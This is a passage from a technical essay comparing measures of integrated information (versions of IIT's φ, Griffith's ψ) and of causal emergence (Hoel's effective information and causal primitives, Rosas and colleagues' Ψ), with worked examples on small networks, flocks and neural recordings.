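The definition of φ has changed several times, and the latest change affects which grain has the highest φ. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue that a perfectly deterministic system has no alternatives, because its present state allows only one next state. They therefore add a second quantity, *intrinsic differentiation*, equal to −log₂ p. It is zero when p = 1, and φ can no longer exceed it.

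A system now needs some noise, but not too much, for φ to be above zero. The simplest case is a single element that keeps its state with probability p. At p = 0.5 its present state gives no information about the next one, and at p = 1 it has no alternatives, so φ is zero at both ends. φ peaks at 0.427 ibits when p = 0.744.

Mayner and colleagues then apply the revised φ to two imperfect AND gates that feed each other. When both gates are off, each turns on with probability p. When only one is on, the chance that the other turns on rises to p + 0.01. When both are on, each stays on with probability 1 − p. The macro description replaces the two gates with a single unit that is on only when both gates are on.

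The pair of gates has the higher φ when p is below 0.096, and the macro unit does when p is between 0.096 and 0.5. At low noise, the macro unit has the lower φ because it is too close to deterministic. If both gates are off, the macro unit turns on only if both fire at once, which has a probability of p², or 0.25% when p = 0.05.

At p = 0.05, the earlier formula selected the macro unit, so the revision reverses the choice of grain for the same circuit. The reasons for the revision come from IIT's account of what it takes for a system to exist for itself. An analyst who only wants a useful description of the circuit has little reason to prefer either formula.

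### Is mutual copying integration?

Griffith objects to φ at a more basic level. Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic ϕ-like Measure*, examined the 2008 version. Averaged over states, its value for a given division is

I(X;Y) − Σ I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ)

where X is the network's present state, Y is its next state, and the sum runs over the parts. This is another whole-minus-sum formula, and it also counts duplicates twice. Suppose one node computes the AND of both nodes, and the other always turns off. The whole carries 0.811 bits and the first node alone carries 0.311, so φ is 0.5. If the second node also computes the AND, the network performs the same calculation twice, the formula subtracts 0.311 twice, and φ falls to 0.189.

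The value for a single state can also be too large. In another network, the first node computes the OR of both nodes and the second copies the first. Only one previous state leads to 10. Given only the first node's present value, the probability of its correct previous value is 1/3. For the second node, the same probability is 1/2. Multiplying these gives the correct previous state a probability of 1/6, so φ is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, although two binary nodes can hold at most 2 bits.

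Griffith's replacement, ψ, is essentially IbDp with a particular next state as the target. ψ divides the network only at the earlier time, whereas φ divides it at both times. When two nodes, A and B, copy each other, A's present value determines B's next value. ψ counts that information as coming from A, but φ counts it as lost because it crosses the cut. Each node separately provides one of the two bits, so ψ counts none of the information as irreducible.

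ψ is also faster to compute, because it needs only two-way splits, as IbDp does. Its search grows roughly as 2ⁿ, compared with n! for φ.

*Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (Griffith, 2026) compares the versions of φ with a new synergy-based measure on small deterministic networks. The values below are averages over each network's states and cover only the cause side, which concerns the previous state.

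| What the two nodes do | φ, 2008 | φ, 2014 | φ, 2023 | φ, 2025 | Griffith, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each copies the other | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 | 0 |
| One computes AND, one is always off | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.354 |
| Both compute AND | 0.189 | 1.484 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.354 |
| One computes AND, one XOR | 1.189 | 1.665 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.750 |
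| Both compute XOR | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.500 |

The AND-XOR network is a half adder, a circuit that adds two bits. Both nodes combine both inputs, but XOR gives the last digit of the sum and AND gives the carry. The network still scores only a quarter as much as mutual copying in the 2023 version, while Griffith's measure ranks it well above mutual copying. The two measures also differ on three-node networks. A ring of three copying nodes has a cause-side φ of 2.000 in the 2023 version and zero under Griffith's measure. For three nodes that turn on when at least one, two and three nodes are on, respectively, the 2023 value is zero and Griffith's is 0.604.

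IIT ranks mutual copying highly because each node's next state depends entirely on the other node, which means any cut changes the system. Griffith accepts that this is integration "for a sense of the term", but he objects that information never comes together anywhere in such a network, because each node has only one input.

The zeros in the 2025 column might suggest that IIT has come round to his view, but they come from determinism. Every network in the table is deterministic, so they all score zero, including the half adder. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, worked out the revised φ for rings of n nodes that copy their neighbours imperfectly. If all nodes are on and each copy is correct with probability η (eta),

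φ = min {2ηⁿ log₂ (2η), −n log₂ η}

Two nodes that copy each other correctly three-quarters of the time have a φ of 0.658 ibits. φ peaks at about 0.75 when η is about 0.77, and it is zero only when copying is perfect or completely random. Noise does not answer Griffith's objection about copying, because each node still receives a single input.

Tanabe also uses these networks to show that predictions from one state don't determine φ. He compares a ring of three nodes with a network in which two nodes copy each other and the third copies itself. If all three nodes are on and η = 0.75, each possible next state has the same probability in both networks. But φ for the whole is 0.494 in the ring and zero in the other network, where the copying pair can be separated from the third node without loss. An analyst who observed only what follows that state would have no reason to divide one network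 but not the other.

Griffith's measure also has a serious problem. Its value of 0.750 for the half adder covers only the cause side, but IIT 4.0 takes the smaller of the cause and effect sides. When Griffith does the same, the version of his measure closest to full IIT 4.0 is zero for all 20 networks he tabulates, and he concedes that the comparison is not very enlightening. The half adder shows how this can happen. After one step it is never in the state 11, so the AND node's following value is always 0. Only the XOR node's future carries information about the present state, which leaves no synergy between the two nodes' futures. For mutual copying, the full calculation also lowers the 2014 version of φ from 2.000 to zero but leaves the 2023 version at 2.000.

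This closest match is the first of four measures in his 2026 paper. The other three combine past and future instead of taking the smaller of two results. In a network with two parts, the past and future of each part are four sources of information about the network's present state. The second measure counts all the information that no single source carries. The third pairs each part's past with its own future and counts the information that neither pair carries on its own. The fourth counts only information that requires all four sources, much as IbAp does for elements. The fourth measure is always zero for deterministic networks, because leaving out one part's future still leaves the entire past, which determines the present. For a fixed division, the second measure is never smaller than the third, and the third is never smaller than the fourth.

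The copying ring is the clearest case of disagreement over which granularity to choose. An analyst can study the wires one at a time to learn each node's next value, and Griffith's zero reflects this. But the analyst has to treat the ring as one system to learn whether some nodes would behave the same way if cut off from the rest.

### Do the measures agree on larger networks?

IIT's φ requires setting a system to every possible state, which is rarely possible outside a simulation, so researchers have designed substitutes that work with recorded data. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies possible substitutes by how they factorise the system, which probability distributions they compare and how they measure the difference. These choices give 420 combinations. Only a handful met a minimum set of attractive properties, and some of those were identical.

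Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, tested six measures on the same simulated networks. One is *causal density*, the average flow of information between pairs of nodes. The other five, which include a version of ψ, all descend from the 2008 φ. That φ can be written in terms of either mutual information or conditional entropy, and the two expressions are equal when every present state is equally likely. They differ when states have the frequencies that occur in recorded data, so each expression gives a separate measure, and these are two of the five. The measure based on mutual information can be negative, while the one based on conditional entropy never is, but can exceed the information in the whole and changes if the variables are rescaled.

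The networks had eight nodes. Each node's next value was a weighted sum of earlier values plus Gaussian noise, and the researchers varied the wiring, the connection strength and the correlation between the noise inputs. The original measures also differ in how they search for a partition, so Mediano and colleagues calculated all of them across splits into two groups of four nodes to keep this difference from confusing the results.

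No two measures agreed consistently across the analyses. Only some seemed to track what the researchers call dynamical complexity, in which the parts of a system behave partly independently and partly as one. Since the researchers had removed differences in partition search, the disagreement came from how each measure defines the loss. Linear networks with Gaussian noise are a narrow test, but they are among the easiest systems to analyse, so the measures are unlikely to agree better on brain data.

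*Beyond integrated information* (2019), a later study, suggests why the measures disagree. It extends PID to split the information that a system's past carries about its future into separate pieces. It then works out whether four of the measures would be positive, negative or zero in a system that contained only one kind of piece. The four combine different pieces, so they measure different quantities rather than approximating the same one more or less well.

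*Integrated information theory* (2026), a review of the theory, argues that nobody can approximate the full integrated information of a human brain from brain scans, because the quantity is not well defined for a human brain. The review describes the measures used in brain-scan studies as proxies and compares them with GDP, which economists use to track living standards without measuring them directly.

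## Causal emergence: a coarser description with stronger causes

Integrated information is sometimes higher for a macro description than for the elements underneath it. In 2013 Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi reported the same pattern for a simpler quantity, effective information, and called it *causal emergence*. They claim that merging states can strengthen a system's causal relations even though it discards detail. If they are right, an analyst should sometimes prefer a coarse description even when the detailed one is small enough to compute.

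Hoel (2025) makes the best case for causal emergence in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starting with the question of what caused a thermostat to read 20°C. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the room could predict the reading. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles was not, because many other arrangements would have produced it too. In another example, an incoming signal can reliably make a neuron fire, even though it does not determine exactly which ions cross the cell's membrane, because random molecular motion affects them. Merging states can remove uncertainty both about which state produced an effect and about which effect a state will produce.

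### Determinism and degeneracy

To measure effective information (EI), the analyst sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records what it does next. Only watching the system can miss causal links. For example, a light switch controls a bulb even in a house where nobody touches it, but observations there would show no mutual information between the two because the switch never varies. Hoel compares the method to a randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments at random so that the patients' own habits cannot distort the result.

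EI is the mutual information between the present state and the next:

EI = H(next) − H(next | present)

Each term corresponds to one way in which a causal relation can be weak:

determinism = 1 − H(next | present) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log₂ n

*Determinism* is 1 when every state has only one possible successor, and 0 when the next state is completely random. *Degeneracy* is 0 when all the next states come up equally often, and it rises as more of the present states lead to the same few successors. Substituting these into the first formula gives

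EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Hoel calls the difference in brackets the *effectiveness* and log₂ n the *size*. A two-position switch that controls a bulb has an effectiveness of 1 and an EI of 1 bit. A dial with 256 positions and 256 levels of brightness also has an effectiveness of 1, but its EI is 8 bits. Merging states always reduces the size, so EI can rise only if the effectiveness rises enough to make up for it.

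A coarser description can have a higher EI even when the system has no noise. Suppose a system has four states, where states 1, 2 and 3 always lead to state 1, and state 4 always leads to itself. Determinism is 1, but degeneracy is 0.59, so EI is 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states leaves two states, each of which leads to itself, and raises EI to 1 bit. In Hoel's own example, a network of six AND gates, the 64 states have an EI of 2.43 bits and the best macro description has 3 bits.

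### The eight-state chain

Merging can also remove noise, as in a simple example of Hoel's. A system has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, it jumps at random to one of those seven, possibly the same one. Once in state 8, it stays there.

When the analyst sets all eight states equally often, all eight next states are equally likely, so H(next) is 3 bits and degeneracy is zero. States 1 to 7 each leave log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and state 8 leaves none. Therefore

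EI = 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits

We can merge states 1 to 7 into a macro state A and call the remaining state B. To set the system to A, the analyst picks one of its seven states at random. A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so setting each half the time gives an EI of 1 bit. Merging reduces the size from 3 bits to 1 but raises the effectiveness from 0.18 to 1.

The gap widens with more noisy states. If 999 states jump among themselves and one stays put, the detailed description has an EI of about 0.01 bits, while the macro description still has 1 bit.

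### What happens when both levels use the same inputs

These comparisons use different input distributions for the two levels, because state 8 comes up one time in eight in the detailed description and half the time in the macro one. A fair comparison would use the same distribution for both, and there are two ways to do this.

One option is to carry the uniform detailed distribution up to the macro level, which gives A a probability of 7/8 and B a probability of 1/8. Since each state always leads to itself, the mutual information equals the entropy of this distribution, which is 0.54 bits, and the macro description no longer has an advantage.

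The other is to carry the uniform macro distribution down to the detailed description, which gives state 8 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other seven states 1/14. The next state then has an entropy of ½ log₂ 14 + ½ ≈ 2.40 bits, and ½ log₂ 7 ≈ 1.40 bits of uncertainty remain once the present state is known. The difference is 1 bit, the same as for the macro description, so the macro description's gain came from changing the input distribution.

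The two levels have equal values here because the seven merged states behave identically. In another of Hoel's examples, the seven states still jump only among themselves, but each has its own probabilities. He reports an EI of 0.81 bits for the detailed description and 1 bit for the macro one. With matched inputs, the detailed description has the higher value, at 0.81 bits against 0.54 when all eight states are equally likely and 1.15 bits against 1 when A and B are equally likely. The data-processing inequality means that the macro description can never have the higher value in a matched comparison.

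Coarse-graining therefore cannot raise EI if every macro state contains the same number of detailed states. In that case, setting the detailed states equally often also sets the macro states equally often, so both levels have the same inputs.

### Hoel's reply: descriptions as codes

Hoel agrees that a macro description "warps" the input distribution, and argues that this is why it is useful. He draws on Shannon's work on noisy communication. A channel's *capacity* is the most information it can carry per use under any distribution of inputs. A sender who uses every signal equally often may transmit less than this, and can get closer to capacity with a good code, which avoids signals that the receiver would confuse.

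Hoel illustrates this with a channel that has four signals and scrambles three of them among themselves. A sender who uses all four signals tries to send 2 bits at a time, but only 0.81 bits get through. A sender who treats the three scrambled signals as one sends 1 bit at a time without errors. A 12-bit message takes 12 uses of the channel instead of 6, but it arrives intact. The channel corresponds to the system's dynamics, and the code corresponds to the macro description. The eight-state chain also has a capacity of 1 bit, and setting its detailed states equally often uses only about half of that capacity.

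The analogy explains why a macro description can be a good guide to choosing interventions. But capacity depends only on the detailed transition probabilities. An analyst who knows them can choose inputs that reach the capacity without merging any states, and Hoel himself notes that no macro description can exceed it. The coarse description just makes good inputs easier to find.

Hoel would call such a choice of inputs a macro model, because he counts leaving out states as another form of macro description. In one example, six of eight states lead to any state at random, and the other two always lead back to themselves. The full system has an EI of 0.63 bits, and leaving out the six random states raises it to 1 bit. The smaller model is perfectly reliable but omits three-quarters of the states.

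He also answers the objection that the experimenter imposes the distribution on the system. In nature, a system may receive a regular pattern of inputs that matches a macro description. If the surroundings of the eight-state chain put it into state 8 half the time, the macro distribution is the realistic one. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the right level depend on facts about the surroundings, which EI does not include.

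### Do other measures of causation agree?

Causal emergence also appears in measures of causal strength other than EI. Renzo Comolatti and Hoel tested more than a dozen of these in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, including measures from philosophy, psychology and statistics. They found that most combine two quantities. The *sufficiency* of a cause is the probability of the effect when the cause occurs, and its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause does not occur. The philosopher Ellery Eells, for example, measured causal strength by how much a cause raises the probability of its effect, which equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1.

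The eight-state chain shows how such a measure can favour the macro level. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/7, so its sufficiency is 0.14. If the system is equally likely to be in any of the other seven states, state 2 follows with probability 6/49, so the necessity of state 1 is 0.88. Eells's measure is about 0.02. For the macro step from A to A, sufficiency, necessity and Eells's measure are all 1.

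However, these two results concern different effects, and landing on exactly state 2 is much harder to bring about than landing anywhere in A. State 1 is already fully sufficient for landing in A, but its necessity is only 1/7, because six of the other seven states would do the same. The gain in sufficiency therefore comes from coarsening the effect, and the gain in necessity comes from coarsening the cause. The gain in necessity is a numerical version of the thermostat argument, and it doesn't depend on making the effect easier to predict.

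Comolatti and Hoel used a chain of 16 states in two groups of eight, which always jumps from one group to the other, so at the macro level it alternates between two states. They varied the chain's determinism, which falls as the jumps get noisier, and its degeneracy, which rises as jumps land on the same states more often. They also tried three input distributions: all states equally likely, the frequencies an observer would see, and "local" changes to states that resemble the actual one. Every measure showed causal emergence under some conditions, and the emergence was strongest when determinism was low and degeneracy was high.

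They concede that causal emergence did not appear in one case, the overall EI under the observed frequencies, which is the same as ordinary mutual information. They reply that some individual transitions still showed causal emergence, and that mutual information does not measure causation. An observed distribution leaves out everything that could have happened but did not, which is what causal questions are usually about.

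But Comolatti and Hoel also criticize the uniform distribution. Suppose a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies. If every alternative is equally likely, the Queen of England's failure to water it counts as much as your friend's as a cause of its death. They prefer local interventions as a compromise. Their survey is evidence against dismissing causal emergence as an accident of one formula, although the dozen measures are not independent tests because they are built from the same two quantities.

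### Is the extra causation real?

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts the calculations but disputes their interpretation. EI measures how reliably someone who intervenes on a system can predict the result. Dewhurst argues that this makes it a good measure of causal explanation, but not of the causal powers philosophers have in mind when they ask whether minds can affect anything beyond what neurons do.

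Dewhurst's main argument is that nobody can intervene on a macro state alone. To put the eight-state chain into A, an experimenter has to put it into some particular state, such as state 3, and the system then does whatever it does from there. If the macro description revealed an additional causal power, something would also have to change at the detailed level, but the only change is in how the experimenter describes the intervention. He concludes that causal emergence is *epistemic*, meaning that it concerns what people can know and predict and adds nothing new to the world.

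Dewhurst does not think this makes it arbitrary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described "real patterns" as regularities that allow a more efficient description than listing every detail. Whether a pattern does this is an objective matter, and Dewhurst regards EI as a possible formal method for finding such patterns. This is enough for someone who only wants to choose a granularity.

Aaronson is also unimpressed by the metaphysics. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, he found little in an essay of Hoel's that even an orthodox reductionist would reject, since everyone agrees that useful predictions require abstraction. Hoel, replying to a reader of his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, wrote that causal emergence fits neither of the usual categories, strong and weak emergence, because the causal relations really are stronger at the higher level.

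### Merges that distort the dynamics

Even as a practical guide, EI can lead us to merge states in a way that misdescribes the system. With a sound coarse-graining, letting the system take a step and then merging its states gives the same result as merging them first and then applying the macro rule. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, call any mismatch between the two results a *closure defect* and point out that the original theory maximises EI without taking it into account.

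A system with three states shows the problem. State 1 leads to states 1 and 2 with equal probability. State 2 leads to each of them with probability 0.4 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. State 3 always leads to itself. The detailed description has an EI of 0.73 bits. Merging states 1 and 2 raises it to 0.76, and no other merge gives a higher value.

In the macro description, the merged state leads to state 3 one time in ten, but the true probability is zero from state 1 and one in five from state 2. If state 3 is a breakdown, an engineer would want to know which of the two states the machine is in, and the description with the highest EI does not distinguish them. The eight-state chain does not have this problem, because all seven merged states are certain to stay within the group.

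Liu and Zhang report that later methods add a safeguard by requiring the macro state to also predict the detailed states to a set accuracy. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes NIS+, a neural network that learns a macro description from data by maximising EI directly. Because the analyst doesn't have to supply the coarse-graining in advance with such a method, checking for defects is even more important.

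### What Causal Emergence 2.0 changes

Hoel writes that his original theory depended on the uniform distribution and selected only one level, even for systems that work at several. *Causal Emergence 2.0* is his attempt to fix both faults. The journal *Patterns* published it in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026).

The analyst begins by listing the possible coarse-grainings and discarding those that are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics. This addresses the problem of closure defects. Each remaining description then receives a score for its causal primitives, or CP:

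CP = determinism − degeneracy

This is the earlier effectiveness measure with size left out. Hoel also uses a version based on average sufficiency plus average necessity minus 1. The analyst selects the description with the highest CP or, if several tie, the one that merges the fewest states. The analyst then traces the longest sequence of merges from the detailed description to this one and records how much CP each merge adds. The total is the system's causal emergence.

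In Hoel's first example, four of a system's eight states have identical transition probabilities. Merging those four into one raises CP from about two-thirds to 1. Further merging doesn't increase CP, so the selected description has five states. The detailed level still contributes that two-thirds, whereas in the original theory the level with the highest EI replaced all the others.

Hoel then measures how widely the gains are spread across the merges. He expresses each merge's gain as a share of the total and calls the entropy of these shares *emergent complexity*. In a system whose only structure is two large groups, most of the gain comes from the last merge, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. When he makes one state in each group behave differently from the rest, more of the gain comes from earlier merges, and the emergent complexity rises to 2.07 bits.

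For the eight-state chain, CP rises from 0.18 to 1. If the analyst merges states 1 to 7 one at a time and sets the states of each new description equally often, the six merges raise CP by 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17 and 0.42. The emergent complexity is then 1.99 bits, close to that of Hoel's example with intermediate structure. But the seven states are interchangeable, so no subgroup of them is a natural intermediate level. At least some of the measured complexity therefore comes from the gradual effect of having fewer states.

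### Does the new version answer the objections?

Hoel says that gains in CP do not depend on the uniform distribution, and the eight-state chain bears him out. CP rises in all three comparisons:

| Input distribution | Information, detailed | Information, macro | CP, detailed | CP, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform at each level | 0.54 bits | 1 bit | 0.18 | 1 |
| Uniform detailed distribution, carried up | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits | 0.18 | 0.54 |
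| Uniform macro distribution, carried down | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.33 | 1 |

For any input distribution, determinism minus degeneracy equals the mutual information divided by log₂ n. With matched inputs, the mutual information is the same at both levels, so the whole gain comes from dividing it by 1 at the coarser level instead of 3 at the finer one.

CP therefore measures how fully a description uses the distinctions it makes. The detailed description distinguishes eight states, but only the distinction between state 8 and the rest affects what happens next. Economy is a good reason to prefer the macro description, but it does not show that the macro states have more influence on the future. Dropping the size also has a drawback, since the two-position switch and the 256-position dial now both score 1. Hoel allows an analyst who wants a single detailed model to bring the size back in.

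The version of CP based on sufficiency and necessity does not use this division. Its gains come partly from replacing precise effects with broader ones, as in the step from A to A, and partly from greater necessity, as in the thermostat example.

Hoel also gives an example of causal emergence that the original theory does not detect. Eight states form two groups of four, and each state jumps at random within its group. EI, the original theory's measure, is 1 bit at both levels, while CP rises from 0.33 at the detailed level to 1 at the coarser one. Hoel calls the EI result counterintuitive, but it follows from the equal size of the groups, which gives both levels the same inputs. As he makes each state more likely to stay where it is, the detailed description becomes more reliable and the gain in CP shrinks to zero.

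Dewhurst's argument still applies after the revision, because an experimenter still has to set a macro state by setting one of the detailed states inside it. Hoel grants that macro descriptions can be fully reducible and that causal emergence disappears when the detailed level has no noise and no two states lead to the same next state. He doubts that this matters for science. He argues that even if all uncertainty came from human ignorance, it would vanish only from a model of the entire universe, which nobody could intervene on from outside.

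Finding the best description is also still hard. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and twenty states in about 52 trillion. Hoel gives a quick upper limit on the gain, which is 1 minus the CP of the detailed description. For the eight-state chain, this limit is 0.82, equal to the actual gain. Liu and Zhang describe another shortcut that uses the singular values of the table of transition probabilities. These values measure how well differences between starting conditions survive a step. For the eight-state chain, two of them are 1 and six are 0, which suggests that two states may be enough. A separate clustering step is still needed to find which states to merge.

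### Effective information and synergy

EI treats the system's state as a single variable, so it does not show whether the elements contribute separately or jointly. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, split it between them. Setting every state equally often makes the elements independent of one another, and Yang and colleagues argue that redundancy is then zero. Synergy becomes

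synergy = EI of the whole − sum of the EI of each element

This is the same whole-minus-sum formula, but it cannot be negative when the elements are independent. For an AND gate, it gives 0.189 bits of synergy, the lowest value the PID equations allow.

Yang and colleagues describe causal emergence as a process in which a macro variable absorbs the synergy between elements. Suppose that at each step one element takes the XOR of two bits and the other switches off. Neither bit alone gives any information about the next state, so all of the effective information (EI), 1 bit, is synergy. If the analyst replaces the pair with its parity, that single variable keeps its value over time and carries the full bit by itself. The synergy is gone, but EI is still 1 bit because each parity value covers two detailed states. A macro variable can therefore simplify a joint interaction without increasing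 EI.

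## Macro variables judged by what they predict

Effective information requires knowing how a system would respond to every possible state. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas and colleagues consider the more common case of an experimenter who has recordings of a system but no theory of how it works. The experimenter proposes a macro variable V, such as the centre of a flock of birds, and checks how well it predicts what the system does next. Rosas and colleagues also use the term "causal emergence", but with passively recorded data "causal" only means that one thing improves the prediction of another.

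Rosas and colleagues test whether a macro variable V predicts better than the separate elements do. The alternative is to test V for closure. A variable can pass either test and fail the other.

### Predicting more than the separate elements

Let X₁ to Xₙ be the elements now, X′ the whole system's next state and V′ the next value of V. Rosas and colleagues call V emergent if it has unique information about X′, meaning information that no single element has:

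Un(V;X′ | X₁,…,Xₙ) > 0

A stricter version requires that no group of up to k elements has the information either. V fails if it depends on only one element, because that element then has all the information V has.

Rosas and colleagues also prove that a system has an emergent variable exactly when its elements have synergy about its next state. An analyst who finds no such synergy can stop looking for an emergent variable. The proof counts the complete present state as a candidate for V, and no other candidate can have more unique information. But the complete state is useless as a summary, so finding synergy doesn't show that a compact emergent variable exists.

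The simplest example is three bits whose next state is random except that the system keeps its parity. If an even number of bits are 1 now, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four states with an even number of 1s, and the same holds for odd numbers. Knowing all three bits does not help predict any single bit of the next state. Only the parity is predictable, and the present parity predicts it perfectly.

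Measuring unique information directly requires a choice of PID measure and enough data on all the elements jointly. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a practical score, Ψ (psi), which is a different quantity from Griffith's ψ:

Ψ(V) = I(V;V′) − [I(X₁;V′) + … + I(Xₙ;V′)]

Each term involves only V and at most one element, so 64 brain electrodes require 65 estimates of mutual information instead of a joint distribution over 64 signals. In the parity-keeping system, the parity carries 1 bit of information about its own future and the individual bits carry none, so Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the system preserves the parity in only nine steps out of ten, Ψ falls to 0.53 bits.

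The result depends on the choice of elements. An analyst could describe the same eight states by the first bit, the second bit and the parity. The parity is then an element, and Ψ = 1 − 1 = 0.

### Why a negative score is inconclusive

Ψ is another whole-minus-sum formula, so it subtracts duplicated information once for every element that holds it. Suppose each of the three elements also holds a copy of one bit that never changes, and V consists of the parity and this bit. V now carries 2 bits about its own future, and each element carries 1 bit about that future, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1. The parity is still emergent, and tracking it alone would have given Ψ = 1.

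The stricter versions of the score make this worse because they subtract the information in every group of k elements. Ten elements form 252 groups of five, so if every group held the persistent bit, the score for groups of five would be 2 − 252 = −250.

A score of zero can also miss an emergent variable. Suppose the parity of three bits determines the next value of the first bit, while the other two become fair coin flips. The next parity is then random, so the present parity does not predict it and Ψ = 0. But the parity does predict the first bit, which no single bit can do. Rosas and colleagues call this *downward causation* and give it a separate score:

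Δ(V) = max over j of { I(V;X′ⱼ) − [I(X₁;X′ⱼ) + … + I(Xₙ;X′ⱼ)] }

Here Δ = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In the parity-keeping system the results are reversed (Ψ = 1 and Δ = 0) because the parity predicts itself but no individual bit. Rosas and colleagues call this *causal decoupling*. In practice, they test for it by checking that Ψ is positive and that V carries no information about any single element's next value. They compare such a variable to "a sort of statistical ghost" because it persists without influencing any element or being influenced by one.

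Ordinary PID cannot separate downward causation from decoupling, because it treats the whole next state as one target. *Beyond integrated information* introduced *integrated information decomposition*, or ΦID, which divides the future in the same way as the present. Two elements have four PID pieces, and ΦID pairs each present piece with each future piece, which gives 16 pairs. If both elements hold copies of a bit that never changes, information goes from redundancy to redundancy. If the first element becomes the XOR of both, information goes from synergy to the first element's unique piece. If the system preserves only the parity of the two elements, information goes from synergy to synergy.

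Causal decoupling is that last piece, and downward causation is the sum of the three pieces that start in synergy and end elsewhere. The number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable as elements are added, with 324 (18 × 18) for three elements and 27,556 for four.

### What a positive score proves

Rosas and colleagues prove that a positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence under any PID that meets certain conditions. Strictly, the proof shows that the system has some emergent variable, not that V is one. One important condition is that the elements' synergy about the whole next state must be at least as large as their synergy about anything computed from that state.

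Two tossed coins left on a table each keep their value, and neither affects the other. Their parity also keeps its value, and neither coin alone gives any information about it, so Ψ = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, as in the parity-keeping system. The coins also pass the practical test for causal decoupling. Yet someone who follows each coin separately can predict everything about the pair, including its parity.

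Whether this counts as emergence depends on how much synergy two separate bits have, which the measures discussed earlier disagree about. The disclosure measure gives 1 bit, which agrees with the positive Ψ. Griffith's measure gives zero, which violates the condition in the proof because the coins have 1 bit of synergy about their parity. Calculating Ψ requires no choice of PID, but a positive Ψ does not prove emergence under every available measure.

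In small systems, an analyst can tell the two cases apart by predicting the whole next state instead of V′. The two coins together carry 2 bits of information about their next state, 1 from each, so studying them separately loses nothing. The parity-keeping bits together carry 1 bit of information about their next state, but neither carries any alone.

Averages raise the same problem. Suppose ten independent signals have Gaussian noise, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value. Their average has the same correlation with its previous value, so it carries 1.20 bits about its next value. Each signal carries only 0.06 bits about the next average, or 0.61 bits in total, so Ψ is 0.59 bits even though the signals never interact. Anyone who uses an average as V should therefore also calculate Ψ for independent signals that are equally persistent.

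### Cellular automata, flocks and a monkey's wrist

The 2020 paper demonstrates Ψ on three systems. One is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns, such as "gliders", travel across the grid like objects. Rosas and colleagues placed up to two moving patterns on a grid of 225 cells, aimed them at each other from random positions and ran the rules for 1,000 steps. V recorded which kinds of pattern were present, but not where they were.

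Over 50,000 runs, V's information about its final value was 0.99 and Ψ was 0.58. V's information about any single cell was less than 0.01, so the patterns also came close to passing the test for decoupling. The random starting positions probably contributed to this result, because a glider could be almost anywhere on the grid and one cell therefore gives little information about which patterns are present.

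Each flock had ten simulated birds, or "boids", which steered towards the flock's centre, lined up with their neighbours and avoided the nearest one. V was the position of the centre. Rosas and colleagues varied the strength of avoidance and averaged 25 runs of 5,000 steps at each setting. Ψ was positive at intermediate strengths, where flocks kept forming and breaking up. When avoidance was too strong, the boids scattered and the centre became hard to predict. Without avoidance, they circled a slowly moving centre that was easy to predict, but each boid carried so much of the same information that the subtraction made Ψ negative.

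The third demonstration used recordings from 64 electrodes on the left side of a macaque's brain while the animal reached for things. Rosas and colleagues trained a model to estimate the position of the monkey's wrist from these recordings and used the estimate as V. They could not use the actual position because it also depends on brain activity that the electrodes missed. On data not used to train the model, Ψ was 1.275 for predictions 8 milliseconds ahead and stayed positive up to about 0.2 seconds ahead.

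They present this as a proof of concept, and the evidence supports no more than that. A wrist barely moves in 8 milliseconds, and V combines many electrodes, so even signals that never interacted might have given a positive score.

### Correcting the score and learning the variable

To reduce the double counting, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add back the information that all n elements share:

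corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × redundancy among all n elements

For the system with both a parity and a persistent bit, this gives −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, which is correct. Further corrections account for information that smaller groups share.

Sas and colleagues repeated the flock simulations and found that the correction raised Ψ from −1.39 to 0.66 without avoidance, and from 0.63 to 0.78 at the intermediate setting. They also analysed six recordings of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a tank. The fish visibly moved as a school, yet Ψ was −0.01 before the correction and 0.98 after it.

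The correction requires a measure of redundancy, and Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any one element has about V. This measure can treat different information as shared. If V records the values of both coins on the table, Ψ is 2 − 2 = 0. Each coin has 1 bit of information about V, so 1 bit is counted as redundant and the corrected score is 1, even though the two bits concern different coins.

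With all the corrections applied, the score under this rule is V's information about its own future minus the best single element's information about that same future. A flock's centre can easily have more of this information than any one bird, and the fully corrected score is higher for the rigid flock than for the intermediate one. The corrected fish result is therefore weaker evidence of emergence than a positive uncorrected score would have been.

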